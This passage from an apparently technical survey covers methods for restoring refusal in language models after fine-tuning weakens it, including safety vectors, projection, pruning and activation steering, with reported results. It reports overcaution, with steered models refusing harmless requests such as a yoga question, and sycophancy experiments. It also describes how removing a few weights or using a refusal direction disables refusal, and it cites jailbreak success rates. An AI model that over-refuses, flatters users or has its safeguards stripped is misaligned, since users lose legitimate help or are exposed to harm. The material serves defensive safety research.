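The model is safe again but has moved 0.75 along the task axis. Fine-tuning settled on 3 to fit its examples, so moving to 3.75 adds no skill and may fit them worse. Heavier damage would make this shift larger. If fine-tuning had moved the model by (3, −2), the repair would need twice as much of the vector and would move the model 1.5 along the task axis.

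A pure vector can still be too strong. Adding (0, 2) to the original damaged model gives a model at (3, 1), which is more cautious than the ancestor and may refuse harmless requests.

Real vectors do mix things in this way. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a vector learned from toxic text could not make Llama-2-7B less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers then compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tunes, including some trained on physics books and novels, and removed from the toxic vector what it shared with them. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved the other abilities.

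### Extracting the main directions

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to purify a safety vector after making it. To make the vector, they fine-tune a copy of the aligned ancestor on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtract the copy's weights from the ancestor's, much as in RESTA. They then run the ancestor on 128 other harmful requests, each paired with the ancestor's own refusal, and record the outputs of every weight matrix.

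A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which these outputs vary most. Each direction i has a singular value σᵢ, which measures how much variation it accounts for. Zhou and colleagues turn these values into shares,

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²,

and rank the directions from largest to smallest. They keep the first r, where r is the smallest number for which those directions account for more than a chosen fraction η of the total entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This lets r differ between matrices. If the columns of U are the chosen directions, the repair adds

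α·UUᵀ·δ_safe,

where UUᵀ removes every part of the safety vector outside those directions. The full method also gives the larger directions more weight. In the invented example, keeping only the safety axis would turn (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and multiplying by 1.25 would then give the pure vector (0, 1).

The method works only if the main directions in these recordings concern safety. They may not, because the recordings all come from harmful requests paired with refusals, and their main directions could include features common to any text. Zhou and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that the parts of the vector that suppress general ability lie outside those directions, and researchers disagree about whether safety has its own subspace.

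Their best evidence is an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the model on jailbreak examples raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the extracted part of that change to the original model, it also refused 98% of the AdvBench requests, but scored 68.5 on BBH and 81.9 on following instructions. The extraction evidently removed much of what had lowered those scores.

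The tests used models fine-tuned for news classification, sorting questions by topic, and medical dialogue, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. After the question-sorting task, Llama-3.1 refused only 4% of the AdvBench requests. LSSF raised this to 100% and left accuracy at 64%, compared with 63% before the repair. RESTA raised refusals to only 33% and cut accuracy to 25%. The gap was much smaller on Qwen-2.5, where RESTA reached 94% refusals and 63% accuracy, and LSSF reached 100% and 68%.

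The comparison is probably unfair to RESTA, because Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues also did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model with a refusal rate of 100% may also refuse some of those. LSSF needs calibration prompts as well as the ancestor and the harmful training examples. On the question-sorting task, as few as 64 prompts gave the same results as 128.

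### Constrained fine-tuning and careful merging

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, change how the twin learns and then how the vector enters the damaged model. They train the twin on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Instead of training the network directly, they train a straight-line approximation of it around the aligned model's weights θ:

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ)ᵀ∇f(x; θ).

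Here θ* is the twin's weights, and ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Under this approximation, the effects of separate weight changes add up. Earlier studies found that vectors learned in this way interfere less with one another. The safety vector Δ is θ − θ*.

The merging step has two adjustments. The first sets the vector's overall strength to

α = β·‖ΔW‖ / ‖Δ‖,

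where ΔW is the fine-tuning update over the whole model. With the default β = 0.1, the safety vector is a tenth as long as the update, so a model that moved further gets a larger correction. The second adjustment multiplies the vector in each layer i by e^(−sᵢ), where sᵢ measures how far the main directions of the safety vector and the update overlap. A layer with no overlap gets the full vector. At sᵢ = 1 it gets 37%, and at sᵢ = 2 only 14%.

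This step weakens safety and interference together and relies on layers with less overlap to restore refusal. LSSF instead removes the unwanted part within a layer.

Wu and colleagues compared EnchTable with RESTA on downloaded specialist models and on one they fine-tuned with LoRA. Each table cell gives the task score, then the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The EnchTable column shows results for the version that changes only the attention layers.

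| Model | Damaged | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, code | 67.4 / 80.2 | 61.6 / 2.0 | 63.2 / 2.9 |
| Llama-3, maths | 59.7 / 47.1 | 44.3 / 4.2 | 57.8 / 0.9 |
| Llama-3, medicine | 73.7 / 8.3 | 61.7 / 23.3 | 70.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, code | 68.3 / 32.4 | 66.2 / 5.6 | 72.6 / 5.4 |
| Mistral, code | 40.6 / 64.8 | 40.6 / 64.5 | 43.6 / 15.0 |
| Llama-3, code with LoRA | 60.1 / 27.3 | 60.1 / 27.6 | 59.5 / 5.1 |

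RESTA failed in two ways. On Mistral and the LoRA model, both scores barely changed, which suggests that the vector was too small to matter. On the medical model, RESTA nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers and lowered the task score by 12 points. That model had suffered little damage, so the vector may have been too strong for it, or the correction a model needs may differ by domain. EnchTable's scaling by the size of the update would help if the vector was too strong, but not if the needed correction differs by domain.

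The vector's strength, β, still has to be chosen carefully. On the code model, EnchTable was safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14, and raising β beyond 0.12 made the model less safe. A linear account of the vector's effect cannot explain this reversal. Finding such a narrow range requires testing the model on harmful requests, so in practice the method needs calibration prompts as well as the weights.

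Wu and colleagues also tested the two halves of the method separately on the code model. Constrained training without the merging adjustments left 80.6% of the answers unsafe, and the merging adjustments without constrained training left 63.7%. Using both left 2.9%. But RESTA, which has neither part, left only 2.0% on the same model, though it lowered the task score somewhat. The test therefore shows that these settings work when combined, but it does not prove that a repair needs both parts.

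EnchTable needs the original pretrained model and an aligned model of the same architecture, as well as the harmful examples. The aligned model must already refuse harmful requests. When Wu and colleagues derived the vector from an unaligned base model, 72.7% of the repaired code model's answers were unsafe. Jailbreaks that used role play, slang or misspellings succeeded less than 10% of the time against models repaired with EnchTable, but requests that misrepresented their purpose succeeded on 25% to 45% of attempts.

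### Subtracting harm, then steering

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) combine a weight change with a second repair that acts while the model runs. For the weight change, they fine-tune an aligned model on harmful answers and subtract the aligned model's original weights from the result. The difference is a harm vector, which is a safety vector with the sign reversed, so they subtract it from the damaged model. To limit side effects, they keep only the 10% of its entries with the largest values and set the rest to zero.

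The second stage uses about 30 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful and a safe answer. It records the activations for both versions, finds the main direction in which they differ, and adds that direction to the activations in every layer as the model processes text. The method therefore needs an aligned model, harmful training examples, and the paired answers.

On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell from 77.3% to 20.0% for the maths model WizardMath and from 64.2% to 24.6% for another maths model, but only from 81.2% to 65.8% for a code model. Most of the improvement on WizardMath came from the weights. On AdvBench, the first stage alone reduced the rate from 79.6% to 51.4%, the second stage alone left it unchanged, and both together reduced it to 37.7%.

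Hazra and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. After the repair, the share of these requests that WizardMath refused fell from 6.1% to 2.6%, and the other two specialised models also refused slightly less. The repair therefore did not simply make the models more reluctant to answer. However, all three were still far from safe, and each had about 7 billion weights.

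### Two opposite fine-tunes

Another way to purify a vector is to make the unwanted changes cancel. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, does this with two small LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. One teaches a behaviour and the other teaches its opposite. The vector is the difference between them:

w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋.

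Both fine-tunes use similar questions, so they should pick up similar changes in topic and format. In the invented example, training towards refusal might move a model by (0.6, 0.8) and training away from it by (0.6, −0.8). The difference is (0, 1.6), which has no task component. Real fine-tunes will not match this closely, but the subtraction removes whatever they share.

The method, called contrastive weight steering, also works for traits other than refusal, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To create training data for a trait, the researchers instruct the model to show it or its opposite, record the answers, and train on them without the instruction. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always suggested the right answer, then gave it problems where the user's suggestion was always wrong.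 Weight steering made the model less likely to go along with the user, and it worked better than steering the activations.

To test refusal, they fine-tuned a model on school maths problems and built the vector from a narrow set of plainly harmful questions. They then tested the model on harmful requests worded like maths problems. Weight steering restored some refusals and preserved the gains in maths, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not work. Mixing the refusal examples into the maths training also generalised surprisingly well, so someone who still controls the fine-tuning may not need a vector.

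Such a vector can also help find damage. The researchers measured the angle between a fine-tuning update and a vector for "evil" behaviour, and in most cases this identified the updates from data known to make models broadly misaligned. They did not need a prompt that made the model misbehave.

The repair needs new supervision, since someone must supply examples of the behaviour and its opposite. The experiments covered fairly simple tasks, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also warns that the method may correct only misalignment that people can recognise and leave subtler kinds in place.

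## Projecting or pruning the fine-tuning update

Projection and pruning remove part of the fine-tuning update, whereas adding a safety vector leaves the update in place and is meant to cancel its harm. Projection removes some of the directions in which fine-tuning moved a weight matrix. Pruning sets individual entries of the update, or the updates of whole layers, to zero. Both methods assume that the part of the update that weakened refusal can be separated from the part that holds the new skill.

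Setting an entry of ΔW to zero returns the corresponding weight to its value in the aligned ancestor. The repair therefore requires the ancestor or an unmerged adapter.

### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known projection method. For each layer, it computes the cosine between the update ΔW and its projection CΔW, where C comes from the alignment matrix V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. If the cosine falls below the threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it leaves the layer unchanged. SafeMERGE later used the same test to choose layers, but it blends in a safety adapter instead of projecting the update.

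The exact projector is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. A faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, took about 9 milliseconds per layer to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version, and restored Llama-2's safety slightly better.

Hsu and colleagues used the published base model as the unaligned model, and got almost the same results with a copy of the chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. The method thus needs two published checkpoints and no data, which puts it at access level 2. But they set the threshold differently for each case, projecting every layer after purely harmful training, 7 of the 64 adapter matrices in Llama-2 after a summarisation task, and about 35% of them in Llama-3. Someone who doesn't know what the fine-tuning data contained would have to test several thresholds on harmful requests, which requires calibration prompts.

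The table shows a usefulness score followed by the attack success rate in percent, measured by keyword search. The usefulness score is ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary, in percent) for the summaries and MT-Bench (a conversation test scored from 1 to 10) for the rest.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Ancestor | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 6.31 / 3.0 | 4.54 / 95.8 | 6.34 / 3.0 |
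| Llama-2, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 34.0 / 3.0 | 50.7 / 45.5 | 49.8 / 8.8 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 6.31 / 3.0 | 5.06 / 86.7 | 5.62 / 6.7 |
| Llama-3, 100 harmful examples | 5.18 / 7.3 | 5.85 / 94.9 | 5.05 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3, summaries plus 100 harmful examples | 28.7 / 6.4 | 49.4 / 20.6 | 49.0 / 10.3 |

The summarisation results are the most impressive, because the models kept nearly all of what they had learned. When the summaries contained no harmful examples, the repair did not reduce Llama-2's score and reduced Llama-3's by about 1.4 points. The 86.7% for Alpaca probably overstates the damage, since GPT-4 gave the same model an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

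### Is it projection or deletion?

When the fine-tuning data was purely harmful, projecting every layer made Llama-2 match the original chat model almost exactly, including on the harmfulness score assigned by GPT-4 (1.055 against 1.058). Discarding the adapter would have done the same, so a safety subspace isn't needed to explain these results.

The substitute C may come close to discarding the fine-tuning update. A true projector leaves everything inside its subspace unchanged, but C rescales it. If V has singular values σᵢ, then C multiplies the i-th direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖. For a square matrix, the average of these multipliers equals the root-mean-square entry of V. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002. If alignment changed Llama-2's weights by similar amounts, C would shrink an average direction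 to 0.2% of its length or less, although the strongest directions of V would keep much more.

If V is square and has full rank, however, the exact projector Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. It did repair Llama-2 in the tests, so either V had a lower rank or rounding errors affected the inverse.

Like SafeMERGE's test, Safe LoRA's test ignores the sign of an update. The update −V would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one, but because ĈV = V, its cosine is exactly 1 and Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. Safe LoRA probably works mostly because it finds a few layers whose updates the model can do without.

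### Deleting layers and shrinking blocks

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the selected updates outright. Their method, SPLoRA, measures the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖ between each adapter matrix and its projection, where P is the exact projector again. It then scores the matrix as

[(s_max − s_min) / IQR] · (d − mean distance),

where the first factor describes the spread of distances across the layers, and removes the ten highest-scoring matrices. Everything in this formula except d is the same for every layer. Choosing the ten highest scores is therefore the same as choosing the ten largest distances.

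Ao and colleagues fine-tuned models on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. SPLoRA, which deletes the updates in selected layers, cut the attack success rate from 25.3% to 6.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 70.5% to 25.6% for Gemma-7B, with summaries about as good as before. Safe LoRA cut the rates to 8.6% and 33.6%. When Ao and colleagues projected the updates in the same layers instead of deleting them, the rates were 6.7% and 29.7%. Deleting worked about as well as projecting, which fits the suspicion that projection contributes little.

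Removing more of the update did not always make the model safer. Llama-2's rate was 7.9% with five update matrices removed, 6.9% with ten, 7.6% with fifteen and 8.6% with twenty. Removing all of them would have restored the model as it was before fine-tuning, which had a rate of 5.2%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they could also mean that the remaining updates work badly without the removed ones.

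*S3LoRA* (2025) scores an update by how strongly it concentrates in a few directions, without comparing it to an aligned model. It needs no extra data or retraining. But concentration is at best an indirect sign of harm, since a narrow, harmless skill could also produce a concentrated update.

A gentler approach is to shrink the suspicious part of an update without removing it. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, point out that a weight matrix has both an input side and an output side. They find the main directions of V on each side, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of its squared size. This splits an update into four blocks: one that lies in the alignment directions on both sides, two that do so on one side only, and one that lies outside them altogether. The method keeps the first block whole and multiplies each other block b by

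γ_b = 1/(1 + E_b/E_ref), with E_ref = E_both + 0.05·E_total,

where E is a block's squared size. Suppose that an update has a total squared size of 100, with 10 in the fully aligned block, 20 in each mixed block and 50 outside. Then E_ref is 15. The mixed blocks shrink to 43% of their length and the outside block to 23%. The result can have up to twice the adapter's rank, so a last step finds the closest matrix of the original rank.

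This formula has no threshold to tune. CSULoRA brought the attack success rate below 2% on both small models tested, while Safe LoRA worked on only one. However, CSULoRA would also preserve −V almost entirely. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the subspace a proxy that may mix safety with other things that alignment training taught.

### Random and learned masks

A mask decides entry by entry which parts of an update survive. DARE, the random dropping and rescaling in one variant of RESTA, is the work of Yu and colleagues. If it drops each entry with probability p, and Δh is the update's original contribution to a layer's output, the expected contribution after rescaling is

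(1 − p) · [1/(1 − p)] · Δh = Δh.

Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the update from models trained for maths and other tasks without much loss in performance, and up to 99% from the largest models. The remaining update has to be rescaled, because dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling made the models noticeably worse. On average, dropping a fraction p of the update without rescaling is the same as averaging with the ancestor at λ = 1 − p.

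DARE is meant for merging several models without interference. It has a weakness as a safety repair, because the calculation that preserves the new skill also preserves the damage. Any gain in safety has to come from its randomness or from the damage being more fragile than the skill.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, train the mask. Their method, SOMF, starts from the update δ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_ancestor and builds

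θ = θ_ancestor + λ·(M ⊙ δ),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and M is the mask. Each entry of M has a trainable number w, which sets the probability of keeping that part of the update to 1/(1 + e^(−w)). A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so during training the method samples values in between:

m = sigmoid[(w + log u − log(1 − u)) / temperature],

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A low temperature pushes m towards 0 or 1. The training data are harmful questions, each with a safer and a less safe answer, and the method adjusts w until the model prefers the safer ones. One version uses the in-between values as the mask, and another rounds them to 0 or 1.

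Yi and colleagues compared SOMF with DARE and RESTA, the safety-vector method, on models fine-tuned for five tasks. They used LoRA on a model with 7 billion weights and full fine-tuning on one with 1.1 billion. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was more or less harmless than the answer from the original unaligned model. Higher scores mean safer answers, and scores can be negative. The table gives scores on CatQA and on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful questions, averaged over the five tasks.

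| | CatQA, LoRA | BeaverTails, LoRA | CatQA, full | BeaverTails, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 76.2 | 52.8 | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 37.2 | 8.2 | 20.3 | 29.4 |
| DARE | 39.8 | 9.6 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 | 39.1 | 46.1 |
| SOMF, two versions | 70.1 and 77.1 | 28.3 and 33.6 | 46.5 and 43.5 | 38.7 and 44.4 |

SOMF was by far the best method after LoRA fine-tuning. In the last column RESTA was slightly ahead, although the paper's averages mistakenly list its score as SOMF's. DARE helped little, and it halved the LoRA maths model's CatQA score, from 38.0 to 18.8. SOMF also preserved skills better than RESTA. The small model solved 15.1% of school maths problems after full fine-tuning, 2.9% after RESTA and at least 15.2% after SOMF.

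SOMF amounts to a second round of safety training, though it resembles pruning. Its mask has one trainable number for each entry in the update, and training on preference data determines all of them. SOMF belongs at access levels 2 and 5, and its success doesn't show that anyone could find the harmful entries without such data.

### How few weights carry refusal

Finding them without training a mask requires a score for each weight. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, adapted two scores from research on making models smaller. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss on an example would change if a weight w became zero:

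score = |w · ∂L/∂w|,

where the loss L is −log p(answer | prompt). Wanda needs no gradients and multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations that reach it. A weight of 0.01 with inputs of size 100 scores 1, while a weight of 0.05 with inputs of size 2 scores only 0.1. Both scores are averages over a set of prompts and answers, so they need calibration data.

Wei and colleagues computed the scores for Llama-2 chat models twice, once on 420 harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Many weights mattered for both. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed refusal, but average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. They then removed only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. These were less than 3% of the total, and removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to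 over 90% while accuracy stayed above 50%. A similar procedure that removed directions instead of single weights needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in each matrix.

Copying the ancestor's values back into that small set of weights may not restore refusal, because fine-tuning can evidently remove refusal without changing those weights. In another experiment, they froze the top-scoring safety weights at the ancestor's values and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% when nothing was frozen, 94% with 48% of all weights frozen, and still 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing made a large difference only with ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%.

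In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to make refusal less dependent on a few critical weights. They gradually remove those weights during fine-tuning while preference training rebuilds refusal elsewhere in the model. This cut the success of some attacks by up to 90% across four models. The method strengthens a model in advance and requires new supervision, so someone who has only the weights can't use it to repair a model.

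### Pruning to repair and pruning to compress

Most pruning is meant to make a model smaller or faster, not safer, so engineers remove the weights that matter least for general performance. This kind of pruning acts on the complete weights, so setting one to zero also removes what it inherited from the ancestor. Yu and colleagues found that their models tolerated losing 90% of the update, but that dropping 10% of the complete fine-tuned weights at random brought performance close to zero.

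Pruning can raise or lower safety, depending on which weights it removes. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of Llama-2's weights at random, both its accuracy and its safety fell. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores left accuracy mostly stable and made the model slightly harder to attack by manipulating how it picks its next words. Compression that ignores safety can therefore damage refusal, but choosing the weights more carefully may avoid this.

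*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for targeted pruning. The researchers looked for weights that help produce harmful answers and removed them, which sharply reduced harmfulness under four kinds of attack. As a control, they removed random weights, matched in number and size within each part of the model, and almost nothing changed, so the effect depended on which weights they removed.

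Pruning to remove a behaviour requires a signed score. SNIP takes the absolute value, so a weight that promotes the behaviour and one that suppresses it can score the same. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a score that predicts whether removing a weight would make the unwanted answers less likely. The method first exempts from pruning the weights that matter most for a second set of answers, which the model should keep, then zeroes the highest-scoring of the remaining weights all at once.

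*Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, by D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP learned unsafe associations from the web, so it has no earlier, safer version to restore. The method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, uses a calibration set of 400 examples for each of 20 unsafe concepts. Each example has a safe picture and caption and an unsafe version of both. The method estimates how much information flows through each weight for safe and for unsafe content, and scores the weight by dividing the unsafe estimate by the safe one. In each layer, it then selects the smallest group of weights that accounts for 2% of the total score and reverses their signs instead of setting them to zero.

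Given an unsafe picture, the original CLIP preferred the safe caption 7.6% of the time, and the edited model did so 20.5% of the time. For unsafe captions, the preference for the safe picture rose from 5.2% to 11.7%. The edited model still usually chose the unsafe match, and its average accuracy on 17 image classification tests fell from 72.7% to 61.3%. Safe-CLIP, a version fine-tuned for safety, chose the safe match more often (34.1% for unsafe pictures and 19.0% for unsafe captions), but its classification accuracy fell further, to 54.2%. Its preference for safe pictures given safe captions also dropped from 73.1% to 50.1%, while the edited model's fell only to 71.2%. D'Incà and colleagues also edited the vision component of LLaVA, a model that describes images, and the share of unsafe descriptions fell from 31.7% to 21.9%.

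### A test against random projections

All the projection methods rest on the assumption that alignment directions are specially connected to safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They computed the difference between each aligned model and its base, found its main directions by singular value decomposition, and took the top k as columns of a matrix U_k. The projector P_k = U_kU_kᵀ keeps only the part of a fine-tuning update that lies in those directions, and I − P_k keeps the rest.

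They compared this top-k projection with two controls. Random-k draws k directions at random from all those the decomposition produced. The random projection takes its directions from a matrix of random numbers, which has no connection to alignment. If alignment directions encode safety, the top-k projection should affect harmfulness differently from both controls.

Fine-tuning on maths problems and fine-tuning on harmful answers each put the same share of the update in the alignment directions. Those directions did, however, affect behaviour more than random ones. Keeping them preserved more of the maths skill after maths training and more of the harmfulness after harmful training.

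The more realistic test used a mix of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues report that removing more of the update reduced both harmfulness and maths skill, whereas a useful filter would reduce only the harmfulness. Removing the top alignment directions reduced maths skill more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harm. The table shows the results for half of the directions. Each cell gives the percentage of maths problems solved, then the average harmfulness score from GPT-4o-mini, on a scale of 1 to 5.

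| Model | Aligned | Top-k | Random-k | Random | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 55 / 1.80 | 53 / 1.63 | 52 / 1.68 | 60 / 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 65 / 1.69 | 64 / 1.62 | 64 / 1.57 | 73 / 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 75 / 1.60 | 76 / 1.46 | 75 / 1.48 | 81 / 1.96 |

The paper labels these scores as results of projections that keep the chosen directions, but its text describes removing them. The label is probably right, because both scores rise as the projection includes more directions. If so, the top-k column shows roughly what Safe LoRA would do with a true projector in every layer, and those projections left all three models more harmful than either control did. Small differences are weak evidence, since even projecting onto 99% of the directions changed harmfulness by 0.16 to 0.29 points.

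Perhaps safety has a subspace that the alignment difference doesn't reveal. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap. For two updates with main directions Q₁ and Q₂, numbering k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap score is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average, so two sets of 400 directions out of 4,096 would score about 0.10 by chance.

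Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. If there were a shared safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because they push refusal in opposite directions. When training on safe answers only replaced ordinary alignment, the safety and maths updates overlapped most. Examining each layer separately did not reveal a distinct safety subspace either.

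### What the result rules out

These experiments are strong evidence against a linear subspace that holds safety and little else, at least one that can be found by subtracting checkpoints. They also suggest why fully projecting an update tends to reduce usefulness. But the experiments tested only one useful task, maths, and the harm came from deliberately harmful examples, so accidental damage from harmless data may behave differently.

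The result can be reconciled with that of Wei and colleagues, who isolated a small set of safety directions and showed that removing them destroys refusal. They found those directions using activations from both harmful and ordinary prompts, not just a weight difference. It is also easier to break a behaviour by removing one necessary part than to restore it by filtering an update.

The result also doesn't rule out adding a safety vector. A projection treats a step towards safety the same as a step away from it, but adding a vector can still move the weights towards safety.

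Other researchers still argue for a safety subspace. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trains adapters on safety data alone and argues that their effect can stay separate from general ability. Even if that is right, creating this separation during training is different from finding one in a finished model. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. The paper proves that these features can locate the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that some features are relevant to safety and define such a subspace, so it doesn't show that real models have one.

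A correction can also depend on the input. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) collects the activations X that harmful prompts produce in a layer, then chooses a projector Π for which ΠX is close to zero. Replacing ΔW with ΔWΠ gives

(W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX,

so the layer treats those prompts almost as it did before fine-tuning, while the update still acts on inputs that point elsewhere. The method applies the projector during training, but the same multiplication would work on a finished update if someone had the ancestor and a set of harmful prompts. It would work best if harmful and harmless requests produced activations in different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found large overlaps there too, so protecting more harmful prompts would probably remove more of the new skill.

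## Steering activations while the model runs

Unlike averaging, safety vectors and pruning, steering leaves the weights unchanged. It changes the activations each time the model processes a text, usually by adding a refusal direction to the residual stream. It seems well suited to the damage that Cao and colleagues found, where a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. But the repair exists only in the software that runs the model, so anyone who copies the weights gets the damaged model unless someone has written the direction into them.

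### Finding a refusal direction

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream at the few tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the answer. For each layer l and each of these positions i, they subtracted one average from the other:

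r(i, l) = (1/128) Σ x(harmful) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless),

where x is the activation at that layer and position. Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as the topic, and leaves what differs between the groups. The groups should therefore be alike in other ways. If the harmful requests were all longer, for instance, the vector would partly represent length.

This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position. A large difference between the averages does not prove that the model uses that difference, so Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by their causal effect. They tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. The procedure uses 320 prompts in total and no training on answers, which puts it at access level 3.

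They repeated this on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they added the chosen vector at its own layer, the models refused even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. People can also use the same direction to weaken refusal.

All 13 models had intact safety training. For a damaged model, the vector could come from the model itself or from its aligned ancestor, though using the ancestor also requires access level 2. Cao and colleagues found that the separation just before the answer shrinks when refusal weakens, so a vector from the damaged model might be too short. A larger multiplier could correct that if the vector still pointed the right way.

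There is little direct evidence that steering repairs fine-tuning damage. Steering alone failed to restore refusals in two tests on maths models, reported in *Safety Arithmetic* and *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. Most other experiments use either intact models under jailbreak attack or models whose refusals were weak from the start.

### Adding the same vector to every request

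The simplest method adds the vector to every token of every request:

h′ = h + λr,

where h is the activation and λ sets the strength. Nothing has to trigger it, and it costs almost nothing to run. At a width of 4,096, it takes 4,096 additions per token in each steered layer.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested constant addition as a baseline for their own method. They disguised 100 harmful questions with seven kinds of jailbreak and used GPT-4o as the judge. With constant addition, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B refused every attack, and Gemma-2-9B refused 99.4%. But Llama then answered only 4% of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in XSTest, down from 92.4%, and Gemma answered 6%, down from 82%. Qwen still answered 71.6% of them, but its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. A smaller λ would do less harm but stop fewer attacks.

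### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal vector v and a second vector c that represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones:

h′ = h + f·α·v, with f = 1 if cos(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise.

Here α is the strength, θ is a threshold, and proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c. The cosine between h and proj_c h equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it is the same whether h points along c or opposite to it. A search over many settings picks the layer, the threshold, and whether steering triggers above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, a cosine below 0.048 at layer 7 triggered steering.

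CAST needs more text than the basic recipe. To get v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings for refusals and for compliant answers, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. To get c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca. Performance leveled off fairly quickly as they added examples.

On 450 new harmful prompts, steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3%, while its refusals of 500 harmless instructions rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. A small Qwen-1.5 model went from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones. These models resemble a damaged model more than most test subjects do, because they refused so few harmful prompts before steering. However, the test was fairly easy, because the harmless instructions came from Alpaca, like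 those used to build c, and the harmful prompts covered the same 45 categories.

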